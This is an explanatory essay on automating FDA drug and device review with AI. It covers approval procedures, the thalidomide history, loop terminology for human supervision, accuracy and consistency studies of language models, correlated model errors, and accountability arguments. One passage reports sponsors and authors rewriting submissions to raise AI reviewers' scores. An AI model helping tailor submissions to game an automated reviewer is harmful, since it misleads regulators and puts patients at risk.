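# Automated regulatory review by AI and the debate over human supervision

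## What regulators review and what it means to automate it

In regulatory review, a government agency examines an application, a product or a proposed rule before deciding whether to approve, refuse or change it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. The products it regulates account for about a fifth of American household spending, according to *Automating FDA Regulation* (Marks, 2022). The FDA and other agencies now use AI for some of the reading, and they accept computer simulations in place of some tests on animals, equipment and people. Unsupervised review would go further by letting the output of at least one step take effect without a person checking that case.

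### From animal tests to a signature

A company that wants to sell a new drug, known as the sponsor, begins with chemistry and animal tests. Before giving the drug to people, it files an Investigational New Drug application containing the animal results, the study design and the lead investigator's qualifications. Human trials then run in three phases, and Marks gives their usual sizes. Phase 1 tests safety in twenty to a hundred people, mostly healthy volunteers, over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in several hundred patients with the disease and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 enrolls a few hundred to a few thousand patients for one to four years. The sponsor then sends the FDA a New Drug Application with the results, the proposed label and a description of the manufacturing process. FDA staff usually take about ten months to review it, or six for a drug with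 priority status. They may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose advice does not bind the agency. Monitoring of the drug in ordinary use after approval is known as Phase 4.

The US legal test for whether a drug works dates from the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which required "substantial evidence" that a drug will have the effect its label claims. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. A controlled trial compares treated patients with similar patients who get a placebo or another treatment. The FDA must also refuse a drug if the sponsor has not run adequate safety tests by all reasonably applicable methods, or if the results do not show that the drug is safe.

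A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. Survival and symptom relief are the obvious endpoints, but they can take years to observe, so the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for direct evidence of benefit. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that has studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation, gives tumour shrinkage as an example. The risk is that a drug improves the surrogate without helping the patient. Surrogates are common on the FDA's expedited routes, and 60 percent of new drugs in 2019 used at least one of those routes.

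Devices follow different rules. For most moderate-risk devices, the sponsor must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, and the FDA then "clears" it, often without a new clinical trial. The highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, need full premarket approval, which requires evidence about the device itself that gives reasonable assurance it is safe and effective. A third route covers low- and moderate-risk devices that resemble nothing on the market. Reviewers deciding on clearance have to judge whether the differences between two devices matter for safety, so clearance may be harder to automate than a simple comparison.

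An official has to sign each drug approval. The statute gives the decision to the Secretary of the FDA's parent department, now Health and Human Services, who delegates it to lower officials. Under the FDA's delegation of authority, division directors may approve applications for drugs with no new molecular entity, meaning no active ingredient new to the agency, and more senior officials sign for the rest. But in 1962 Congress specified that only the Secretary, or whoever is acting as Secretary, may suspend an approval immediately because of an imminent hazard.

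The signature on a regulatory decision does not always show who made it. FDA policy treats the signing official as the decision-maker for some types of decision and leaves staff to agree on a decision-maker for others. In January 2026, the trade journalist Sutter reported in *FDA Voucher Program Approvals Will Come From Product Centers, But Ambiguity Lingers* that experts could not tell who held signing authority in the FDA's national priority voucher programme. The department answered that recommendations from the heads of the FDA's centers do not bind the signing official. Sutter's follow-up, *US FDA CNPV Reviews Clarified* (2026), noted that officials could still feel pressure to follow the recommendations.

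### The steps inside a review

The FDA's *Guidance for Review Staff and Industry* (2005) divides the work into a decision on whether to accept the file, planning, the review itself, an advisory committee meeting and an action phase. Discussing automation requires a finer division, because a machine might be good at one part of the review itself and bad at another.

| Step | What a machine would have to do | Kind of question |
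|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Compare the file with the list of parts the rules require | Fact-finding |
| Summary | Condense the file without losing anything that bears on the outcome | Fact-finding, with a judgement of relevance |
| Data verification | Trace reported figures back to patient records, and translations to their originals | Fact-finding |
| Reanalysis | Rerun the sponsor's statistics on the raw data, then again under other assumptions | Fact-finding, once somebody has chosen the assumptions |
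| Specialist assessment | Work out, as a chemist, pharmacologist or physician would, whether the evidence supports the claims | Fact-finding, except for how much proof is enough |
| Weighing of benefit and risk | Set likely harms against likely benefits for the patients concerned | Value judgement that rests on facts |
| Decision | Approve or refuse, with legal effect | Value judgement and use of public authority |
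| Reasons | Give the grounds that really produced the decision, so that others can contest them | Fact-finding about the decision, and a defence of its values |

The agency's most famous file shows several of these steps. In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Her supervisors thought it was an easy one. Three people reviewed it, as Kelsey recalls in a memoir on the FDA's website. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found that the company had made mistakes in translating its German papers, though Kelsey was not sure the mistakes mattered. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned whether animals' tolerance of large doses proved much, since they absorbed so little of the drug. Kelsey found that many of the doctors' reports, about thirty as she remembered it, were closer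 to testimonials than to scientific studies.

Early in 1961, while browsing the *British Medical Journal*, she found a letter about painful nerve damage in patients on thalidomide. The issue was dated 31 December, but she remembered a mail strike delaying it for weeks. Software might have found the letter sooner if it searched new journals every day, but it would have missed the letter if it read only the company's file.

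The most obvious reason to want help with reviewing drug applications is their size. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, but Kelsey wrote that later ones came in 150 to 200 volumes or more, each about as thick as a big-city telephone book. Summarizing such a file saves a lot of time, but whoever writes the summary also decides what the next reader will see.

The line is hard to draw in the lower half of the table. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, a distinction that helps here. Suppose a model makes the factual claim that a drug will cause liver failure in three patients out of ten thousand, and it is correct. Most people would accept that risk in a drug for a lethal cancer and reject it in a sleeping pill, and more data on livers would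 not settle where the limit lies. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on a surrogate endpoint, against the advice of its own expert committee. Three members resigned, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history", as Marks reports. The dispute was partly about what the trials showed and partly about how much doubt a regulator should accept when patients have few alternatives.

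An agency could try to settle such questions beforehand by writing the acceptable level of risk into a rule and having a machine apply it. Whoever wrote the rule would then make the value judgement, and each case would become largely a matter of fact. This might work for routine products. It is poorly suited to rare diseases, because the rule would have to foresee the cases in which the usual standard should be relaxed. The AI Now Institute describes how FDA staff make that decision by weighing the difficulty of finding patients against the need for proof.

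### In, on, over and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which the system observes, acts and observes again. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before the system takes it. A person *on the loop* monitors the system as it acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the goals and checks overall results, for instance by auditing last year's approvals, but does not see individual decisions before they take effect. When everyone is *out of the loop*, the system runs alone, perhaps after some initial instructions.

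Usage varies a good deal. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines "in the loop" by approval, as above, whereas *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves it for constant physical control, like a driver's over a car. Hardly any office work would meet the second definition, so the approval definition is the useful one for regulatory review. Under that definition, unsupervised review includes more than the fully autonomous case. An agency whose officials stay over the loop is running unsupervised review, and an agency whose officials are on the loop is doing so for every application that nobody checks.

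*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to describing human supervision in terms of a "loop". The term comes from the remote control of robots, where the result of each action flows back to the operator. Decision systems draw on information from many places and don't routinely receive the outcomes of their decisions. The objection is strong for drug approval. Regulators may not learn of a bad approval for years, and they may never learn of a bad refusal, because patients never took the drug. An official who is supposedly "on the loop" may therefore have few results to monitor. People who write about automation still use the terms, which at least distinguish approving a case from being able to stop it.

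### Approval by silence, 1938 to 1962

Approval without a human decision is older than AI. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent that nobody had tested, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The FDA's history of the act, *Part II*, recounts that manufacturers had to prove a drug safe before selling it. But an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government refused it or postponed the date, at most to the 180th day, so a company could sell its drug if the FDA did nothing.

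Kelsey describes what this meant for a small staff of about a dozen medical officers, a number of them half-time. On day fifty-nine somebody would check with the reviewer that a letter had gone out if there was cause for concern. The fear was that someone would be "asleep at the switch", and she understood that this had happened once. Her report of that lapse is hearsay, written down long afterwards, and it doesn't show how many drugs went through after only a glance. Companies knew that the deadline could work in their favor. In the Seventh Circuit's *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973), the promoters of Krebiozen, a supposed cancer treatment, claimed that their applications of 1954 and 1961 had taken effect automatically when the review period ran out. They lost because the agency had replied each time that the application was incomplete, the second time in an eight-page letter sent on day fifty-seven.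 An incomplete application did not count as filed, so the clock had never started.

This law allowed a decision without a decider, but it did not automate judgement, because no machine assessed anything. It still matches the formal definition of a human on the loop in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), in which the process produces a decision if left alone and a person can prevent, modify or override it. The 1938 clock also shows a difficulty with putting a person in that position. If the sixty days ran out, the drug went on sale whether the reviewer had studied the application and in effect approved it or had forgotten about it, so nobody could tell from the outcome which had happened.

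Kelsey and her colleagues never approved thalidomide. They kept finding Richardson-Merrell's application deficient, so the company had to keep resubmitting it. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following spring. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* counts about 10,000 affected infants worldwide and 17 reported cases in the United States. The American cases reflect a gap in the law, which let the company distribute the drug to more than 1,200 physicians while its application was pending. Those physicians gave it to some 15,000 to 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant.

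The 1962 amendments, which Senator Estes Kefauver had sought for years, dealt with both weaknesses. Sponsors now had to prove effectiveness as well as safety. The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval, and a new drug needed "an affirmative decision by the agency", as Clarke puts it in the FDA's *50 Years*. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the sponsor a hearing, and if it missed that deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The government could now demand reports of animal tests before any human trial, and it had to require patients' consent except where the investigator thought consent unfeasible or against the patient's interests. Sponsors also had to keep records of experience with a drug after approval.

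In 1962, Congress reversed the default for new drugs. Until then, a drug could go on the market if the regulator did not act on its application, but since then it has had to wait for approval. Designers of automated review face the same choice, because a system that can approve applications may wrongly let one through, while a system that can only hold them for a person to examine may wrongly delay one.

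### Two substitutions

"Automating" the FDA can mean replacing the reviewer with a machine, or replacing the physical test whose results the reviewer reads with a simulation. Either can happen without the other. When FDA staff use Elsa, the agency's internal AI assistant, to summarise an ordinary clinical trial, the evidence still comes from real patients. In 2018, FDA scientists completed a simulated trial of breast imaging on 2,986 virtual patients, but a person can still decide what the results of such a trial mean for a product. Despite his paper's title, Marks writes chiefly about simulation, which he compares to the surrogate endpoint. In both cases, the agency accepts an inference where it once asked for direct observation.

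Replacing physical tests with simulations requires different evidence from replacing human reviewers with machines. A regulator can trust a simulation if its output closely matches what happens in animals, on the test bench or in patients. Before relying on a machine reviewer, the regulator needs to know whether it finds the errors that good reviewers find, and whether it is proper to leave the remaining judgement to it. If an agency made both changes at once, one model might be assessing the output of another, with no patient or official involved.

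The dispute is over how far either substitution should go, and especially whether any step of a review should take effect without a person checking the individual case. Supporters of simulation, in industry and at the FDA, expect cheaper and quicker development and fewer people exposed to untested products. Marks fears weaker proof, industry influence hidden inside models, and decisions that no one can properly explain. Researchers can test some of these points, such as whether human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes and whether simulated results match those in real patients. But accuracy figures alone cannot settle whether a public agency may hand over a choice about acceptable harm, even to a machine that chooses well, because that is a question about authority.

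## The argument from speed, consistency and accuracy

The practical case for taking people out of a review step is that results would improve. Officials take months to decide, disagree with one another, get tired, and seldom find out how often they are wrong. If a machine could do the same step faster and with fewer mistakes, keeping a person there would do harm, partly by making patients wait longer for good drugs.

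### Machines against real officials

The best-known version of the argument is in *Regulating by Robot*, by the American legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2017). They wrote about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict new cases. Most of the article is about law, but they also argue that agencies make many routine judgements of the kind that machine learning has already improved in business. Coglianese later added, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, that critics should compare a machine with an agency's actual officials, whose reasoning can also be biased and hard to inspect, rather than with an ideal decision-maker.

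In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) list failings in human decision-making. Tired people react slowly and forget things. People look for information that confirms what they already believe, and groups often make this worse because members keep their doubts to themselves. The outcome of a US disability claim varies markedly with the official who handles it, and using a single model should prevent such unequal treatment. Coglianese and Lai also think that an agency could correct one shared algorithm more easily than retrain a large staff.

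Their evidence that machines do better comes from other kinds of decision. One study they cite estimated that an algorithm deciding on bail could cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no change in crime. Another estimated that environmental regulators could find up to 600 percent more water polluters if an algorithm chose which plants to inspect. Both figures are projections, and both tasks have outcomes that somebody can check fairly soon, such as whether an inspector finds a violation. There is no such record for a refused drug, so these results are only weak evidence about drug approval.

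Coglianese and Lehr give an example closer to product safety, the US Environmental Protection Agency's ToxCast program, which uses laboratory data to predict which chemicals are toxic. Analysts estimated that one application of it could save the government $980,000 for each toxic chemical it identified. But the agency used ToxCast to choose chemicals for further testing, so a wrong prediction changed a chemical's place in the testing queue and did not approve or ban it.

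### Delay and the queue

The FDA's leaders argued for AI on grounds of speed. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its center for vaccines and gene therapies, published their priorities in the medical journal JAMA. Jewett (2025) reported for the New York Times that they wanted AI to "radically increase efficiency" in approval decisions. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*, the AI would make a "first-pass" through applications that can exceed 500,000 pages, and pilot programmes would give sponsors a decision in weeks. Makary and Prasad did not propose letting AI decide on applications.

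Their evidence that such speed was possible had little to do with AI. They pointed to the FDA's rapid reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic, under a programme that, as Fierce Biotech noted, did not mention AI. They also wanted sponsors to submit manufacturing plans and draft labels before the main trials ended, which would save time whether people or AI reviewed them. So an agency could probably get some of the speed while keeping human reviewers involved.

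The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025), quotes a forecast by the AI policy writer Dean Ball that makes the argument for speed more urgent. Ball expects that towards the end of the decade a single company might announce ten computationally validated drugs in a week, while a record backlog at the FDA keeps them from patients. He thinks the agency will eventually try to clear the backlog in a way that many people will call reckless. Tabarrok agrees that the FDA will be strained and adds that other regulators, especially China's, may become competitive with it.

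In the nearer term, Tabarrok hopes for new uses of old drugs, because US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose. When the RECOVERY trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped some COVID patients, doctors began prescribing it within hours. Tabarrok thinks a million people would probably have died if doctors had needed to wait for new FDA efficacy trials. The example shows how harmful delay can be, but that delay would have come from more trials rather than from reviewers reading slowly, and the doctors were acting on a trial in real patients.

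To illustrate Ball's backlog, suppose an agency can decide 1,000 applications a year and receives 1,200. The backlog grows by 200 a year, so after five years a new application waits a year for review. Raising capacity by a fifth, through either software or more reviewers, would stop the growth. In June 2025 Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA had already missed several target dates that year and that recent layoffs had included people who worked on drug reviews.

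### An invented example

Even when the error rates are known exactly, it can be unclear which reviewer is better. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 1,000 applications, 100 for unsafe products and 900 for good ones.

| | Human review | Machine review |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe products approved, of 100 | 5 | 8 |
| Good products refused, of 900 | 45 | 27 |
| All errors | 50 | 35 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 96.5% |
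| Time to decision | 200 days longer | 200 days shorter |

The machine is more accurate overall and much faster, but it approves three more unsafe products. To compare the two, let U be the harm from approving one unsafe product, R the harm from refusing one good product, and D the harm from keeping one good product from patients for one more day. Human review approves 855 good products, each 200 days later than the machine would, which makes 171,000 product-days of delay. The total harm is then:

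- human review: 5U + 45R + 171,000D
- machine review: 8U + 27R

Machine review does less harm if 3U is less than 18R + 171,000D, which simplifies to U < 6R + 57,000D.

If delay does not matter, so that D is zero, machine review is better only if an unsafe approval is less than 6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If refusing a good product deprives patients of it for ten years, one day of delay is 1/3,650 as bad as a refusal, and the limit rises from 6 to about 22. Someone who thinks an unsafe approval is 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should therefore prefer human review if delay doesn't matter and machine review if it does. Someone who thinks it is 30 times as bad should prefer human review either way.

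The answer also depends on how many unsafe products sponsors submit. If 300 of the 1,000 products were unsafe and both reviewers' error rates stayed the same, the limit with delay included would fall from about 22 to below 6. A surge in poorly understood candidates would therefore strengthen the argument from capacity but weaken the one from accuracy.

Someone has to choose U, R and D. Designers can often make a model stricter, so that it approves fewer unsafe products but refuses more good ones. To decide how strict to make it, they must say how many errors of one kind are worth one of the other. Coglianese and Lehr called this the cost ratio and asked who should have the power to turn a moral judgement into a number. They worried that junior analysts might set the ratio while tuning the software, without realizing how important it is. Human reviewers also weigh the two errors, but mostly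 without stating a ratio, so publishing one would at least give the public something to dispute. Coglianese and Lehr still doubted that the most consequential regulatory decisions could be expressed this way, and expected machine learning to inform those decisions without making them.

### How consistent and accurate current models are

Large language models, the kind of AI behind the FDA's assistant Elsa, do not automatically treat like cases alike. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two online services. The models had to judge whether public FDA documents on blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Suzuki sent each of 70 requests, unchanged, five times a day on two days. In twelve of the fourteen model-service combinations,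 the verdict changed for at least one request. The least stable combination changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 requests within a single day. When asked whether a study had used at least two meters, with ten measurements per glucose level on each, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

Engineers can fix this inconsistency. One cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on how a server groups the requests it receives. Suzuki ran an openly available model on his own server with settings that remove this effect, and got identical output all 700 times. He then built a complete system, from scanning the documents to writing the verdict, that reproduced 776 assessments exactly. He works for a company and tested his own system, so independent replication would help, but the result suggests that the inconsistency comes largely from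 how companies run the models.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same text treats applicants equally only in a narrow sense. If two sponsors describe equivalent trials in different words, the model may give them different answers. A consistent model can also repeat the same error across applications.

Accuracy can be measured where there is a trustworthy answer key. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 17,000 questions, developed with FDA reviewers, about drug labels, the official documents that describe a drug's use and risks. Given the whole label, ten models correctly answered on average 53 percent of the questions about a single section and 40 percent of those that required combining two. When the models were given only the relevant passages, the single-section score rose to about 80 percent, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the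 right place in a long document. Those error rates would be far too high for unsupervised use. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, such as GPT-5.2, and may well do better.

Supporters of automation can reply that hardly anyone has given officials the same test. Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, argues that regulators should hold people and machines to the same measurable standards, including checks for fatigue and bias. He is right that both need testing. To judge the models' 53 percent, an agency would want to know how its own reviewers score on the same questions in the time they normally have.

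### The same mistake in every file

When an agency's only model misreads a certain kind of table, the mistake recurs in every file that contains one, whereas a tired reviewer's misreading affects a single file. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan on this general problem: a scoring rule may look like the best choice for each decision-maker separately, but when all of them use it their failures coincide, and society can be worse off than with noisier, independent judges.

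The obvious remedy is to require approval from a second model as well. In the invented example, if both models have the same error rates but err independently, fewer than one of the 100 unsafe products will get past both on average, though at least one of them will refuse about 53 good products. If they err on the same products, all eight unsafe products that the first model approves will still get through.

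Real models seem to lie between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guesses. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had built the models. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated weaker models' scores because the grader counted shared mistakes as correct, which is a bad sign for any plan to have one AI check another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement, though the answers to some questions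 may have leaked into the training data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes how much such figures prove. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on assumptions about difficulty. The criticism seems right about the causes of agreement, but if two models miss the same dangerous drug because the case is hard, patients are no safer than if the models had missed it because they shared training data.

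A better reply is that an agency can look for repeated errors and correct them all at once. Engstrom and Ho (2019) propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide, so that their decisions can be continually compared with the machine's. This would work well for common errors but less well for rare ones. If the agency in the example set aside a random tenth of its 1,000 applications, the sample would have about a 43 percent chance of containing none of the eight unsafe products the machine would approve.

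### New products and old decisions

Coglianese says that machine learning needs a well-defined objective, a repeated task, and a lot of data. A first-in-class drug, which acts on the body in a way no approved drug does, lacks the data almost by definition. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, give the example of an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people. They argue that no algorithm's confidence can replace a real trial of such a drug.

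An agency could respond by letting machines review only familiar products, such as generic drugs or devices that closely resemble existing ones. This is sensible, but a person or a machine must first decide which products are familiar, and that decision can be wrong, as it could have been with thalidomide, which had looked like an easy case.

Familiar products raise a different difficulty, because a machine reviewer would naturally be trained on the agency's past decisions. It would learn the officials' mistakes along with their good judgement. For example, it would treat the disputed approval of aducanumab as a correct answer. Coglianese and Lai acknowledge this problem of learning from biased data.

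Developers could instead train the model on later patient injuries and product withdrawals, but those records exist only for products that reached the market. In the invented example, developers could eventually use them to identify the unsafe approvals, but not the 45 or 27 good products that the reviewers refused, so a model trained on them might become too cautious. Engstrom and Ho's reserved cases would also help by showing where people and the machine disagree. An agency would still have to work out which verdict was right, perhaps by sending each disputed file to a panel that did not know which one came from the machine.

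### Sponsors writing for the model

Sponsors want approval, so they would have a strong incentive to learn what a reviewing model scores highly. *Government by Algorithm*, a report on AI in US federal agencies, lists this kind of gaming as a risk. It has already appeared in scientific publishing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes studies in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised their scores from AI reviewers.

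Sponsors write for human reviewers too, and have long hired specialists who know what the FDA wants to read. A company cannot test drafts on the official who will review its application, but it might be able to test them on the same model, or one much like it. The model's consistency would then be a weakness, because it is easier to tailor an application to a model that always gives the same answer than to a group of people who disagree.

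An agency could reduce the problem by having the model reanalyse patient data instead of judging the sponsor's prose, since wording cannot change a death count. Random human checks would also make gaming riskier, especially if misleading statements were penalised. Neither remedy helps much when the task is to assess an argument, such as judging whether a sponsor has explained away a worrying result.

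### Trials take longer than reviews

Even a perfect machine reviewer would shorten only part of a drug's path to patients. Epstein and Niazi put the whole process at 10 to 15 years, so the 200 days saved in the example would be about 4 or 5 percent of it. They think AI can speed up the search for promising molecules but does little to shorten the work of proving that a drug helps patients. They expect testing and approval to become the slowest steps once discovery gets faster.

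One argument for faster review is that a day saved at the end of drug development is worth more than a day saved earlier. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so time saved at the start goes mostly to drugs that will never reach the market. By the time a sponsor applies for approval, trials have eliminated many of the failures, and patients could benefit immediately from the drugs that work. Makary and Prasad made a related point, writing that the time between trial results and decisions "must be shortened", as RAPS reported. The argument for speed is a good one, but it does not show that human supervision has to be removed.

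Ball's wave of AI-designed drugs would also have to go through trials before the final review. If a machine cleared applications for human testing faster, more trials could begin, but the trials themselves would run no faster and might compete for the same patients.

Tabarrok hopes medicine will eventually depend less on trials, and compares it to car repair, where a mechanic who has diagnosed the fault simply fixes it. Epstein and Niazi accept fewer trials only where little uncertainty remains. They give the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs. Comparing the two drugs in the laboratory can sometimes make another trial in patients unnecessary. Dropping a trial that lasts a year or more would probably save more time than automating the review, and an official could still read the file.

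## Legitimacy and accountability when a machine decides

Reviewing drug applications faster and more accurately than the FDA's staff would not by itself justify letting a machine decide them. A university laboratory with an excellent record of spotting dangerous drugs still can't ban one, because Congress gave that power to a public agency. Critics of automation argue that the agency's legitimacy, its rightful claim to that power, depends partly on how its officials reach decisions. They also argue that accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and take the consequences, and that nobody can properly do this if no person made or understood the decision.

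### Why agencies have the power to decide

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that when programmers translate a government rule into software, they inevitably alter it in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) gives the example of Colorado, whose benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. The software had staff ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required, and it denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in violation of state law.

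Calo and Citron then make a broader argument about why agencies exist at all. Combined with Citron's earlier point about participation, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress may give power to unelected officials because they are experts, can adapt to new circumstances, give reasons and hear the people affected.
2. Agencies that automate often rely on systems that their officials do not understand and that leave little room for discretion, individual treatment or reasons.
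3. Automation therefore weakens the justification for giving those agencies power.

Calo and Citron ask why a legislature should hand its authority to an agency that passes the work on to a vendor, whereas most critics of government software ask how to restore the fairness people lost when a machine took over. They recommend choosing technology that adds to an agency's expertise, and they don't want to abolish agencies or keep computers out of them.

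Their opening example is from Arkansas. In 2016 the state stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and hired a software company to build an algorithm for the job. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, a toilet or medicine. In federal court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They had missed errors that the residents' side found, and in many cases lacked the expertise to find them. The court stopped the state from using the system.

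The Arkansas case is good evidence for the second premise because the state had bought a system it could not check. It is an imperfect guide to the FDA, which employs statisticians, chemists and physicians who could test a model against their own judgement. According to figures Marks cites, federal agencies' own staff had built about 84 of the 157 federal AI systems counted in a 2020 survey, and contractors had built nearly 50. Large language models have probably shifted that balance towards outside suppliers, because only a few companies can afford to build the best ones.

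The first premise can also be disputed. The president appoints the head of the FDA, Congress can rewrite the agency's statute, and courts can overturn its decisions. All of this would still be true if the agency used a machine. But these checks work only if somebody outside the agency can find out what it did and why.

Coglianese (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, arguing that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than agencies do now. The disagreement is largely about what counts as expertise. An accurate model can supply it if it means reaching correct conclusions, but the agency needs people who still practise if it includes noticing that something doesn't fit, as Kelsey's colleague did with the mistranslated German papers. Reviewers who never read files will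 eventually be unable to check the machine that reads them. Engstrom and Ho's proposal to reserve a random share of cases for people would also help by keeping the staff in practice.

### The responsibility gap

The argument about accountability does not depend on any theory of why agencies exist:

1. To be accountable for a decision, a person must be able to explain why it came out as it did and must have had some control over it.
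2. When an opaque model decides without supervision, no person can explain the individual decision, and no person had a chance to change it.
3. The model can't take that person's place, because nobody can dismiss it, fine it or vote it out.
4. So nobody is accountable for the decision.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) defend a version of the argument that holds even if the machine is better than any official. They call a system "answerable" if an agency can log its outputs, inspect its logic and audit its performance. In their view, accountability also requires a person or institution that others can punish, remove or overrule. Citizens must be able to trace authority from the decision back through officials to the people they elected. Having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because it lengthens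 the chain without ending it in a person.

From this, Engin and colleagues derive the Non-Delegable Core, a class of decisions in which a human decision-maker must always take part. It covers decisions about fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, and moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. Drug approval seems to qualify on several counts. Refusing a drug uses state power to keep it off the market, approving one can lead to injuries that withdrawing it later will not undo, and the acceptable level of doubt varies with the disease. Checking whether a file is complete would normally fall outside the core. But the boundary is unclear, because almost any step in reviewing a medicine might contribute to a death, and they leave it to people in each field to draw the line.

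Their reasoning is weakest where they move from "authority must end in a person" to "the person must take part in each decision". As they describe it, a government minister traditionally answered to parliament for every decision made under the minister's authority, and the minister can't have seen most of them. They reply that decisions in the core arise in circumstances nobody foresaw, so the people who wrote the rules have not really decided them. This is convincing for the first drug of its kind but much less so for the fiftieth generic copy of an old one.

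Accountability involves both explaining a decision and taking the consequences for it. A statute could name an official who takes the consequences of everything a given model decides, much as employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes. But if nobody can explain a decision, a statute cannot enable the official to do so. Responsibility for the consequences can also be hard to assign if the law has not settled it beforehand. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful welfare debts, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

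### Marks on AI as a regulator

Marks writes about AI as a regulator, where a model's prediction helps the FDA make a decision about another product. Most legal writing about AI at the FDA instead concerns AI as a product, such as diagnostic software the agency must approve. Marks treats simulation as the latest step in a long retreat from direct evidence.

In his account, the FDA earned its reputation in the twentieth century by requiring trials that showed whether patients got better. Under pressure from companies and patient groups, it then accepted surrogate endpoints on its expedited routes. Surrogates are often poor guides to whether patients benefit. A 2015 review of cancer trials found a low correlation between surrogates and overall survival in 52 percent of the studies it covered, and a high correlation in only 23 percent.

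The best surrogates lie on the causal path between a disease and its outcome, while the worst are only correlated with the outcome. Both are measured in real people, whereas a simulated trial predicts what the measurement would be. Randomised trials guard against unknown causes by spreading them evenly, on average, between the treated and untreated groups, but a simulation may leave out a cause that its builders didn't know about. Marks therefore calls simulations surrogates for evidence of causation and thinks they may be even less reliable than ordinary surrogates. This seems too sweeping, because the criticism applies well to a model that has only learned correlations from past patients, but less well to one built on established physics, such as a model of blood flow through a pump.

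Marks's worry about industry influence is more specific to regulation. Companies usually build the models that produce evidence about their own products, and the FDA's device reviewers generally read the resulting reports without running the simulations themselves. An assumption that favours the product can be built into code or training data that the company treats as a trade secret, so the output looks like neutral science. If the output later proves wrong, Marks expects the public to lose confidence in the agency as well as in the model.

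One of his examples shows several of these problems. In 2018 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced that a molecular model predicted that compounds in kratom, a plant product that millions of Americans take, affect the body "just like opioids". The software came largely from a private drug company, and the FDA had not invited public comment on it. That year the FDA's parent department rejected the evidence as insufficient for a ban and warned that a ban could harm users. The Environmental Protection Agency had been more careful with a comparable model in 2015, when it asked for comments and cautioned readers that a prediction of harm was not an official finding. In the kratom case, the safeguard that worked was another official who had the power to say no and had not committed himself to the model.

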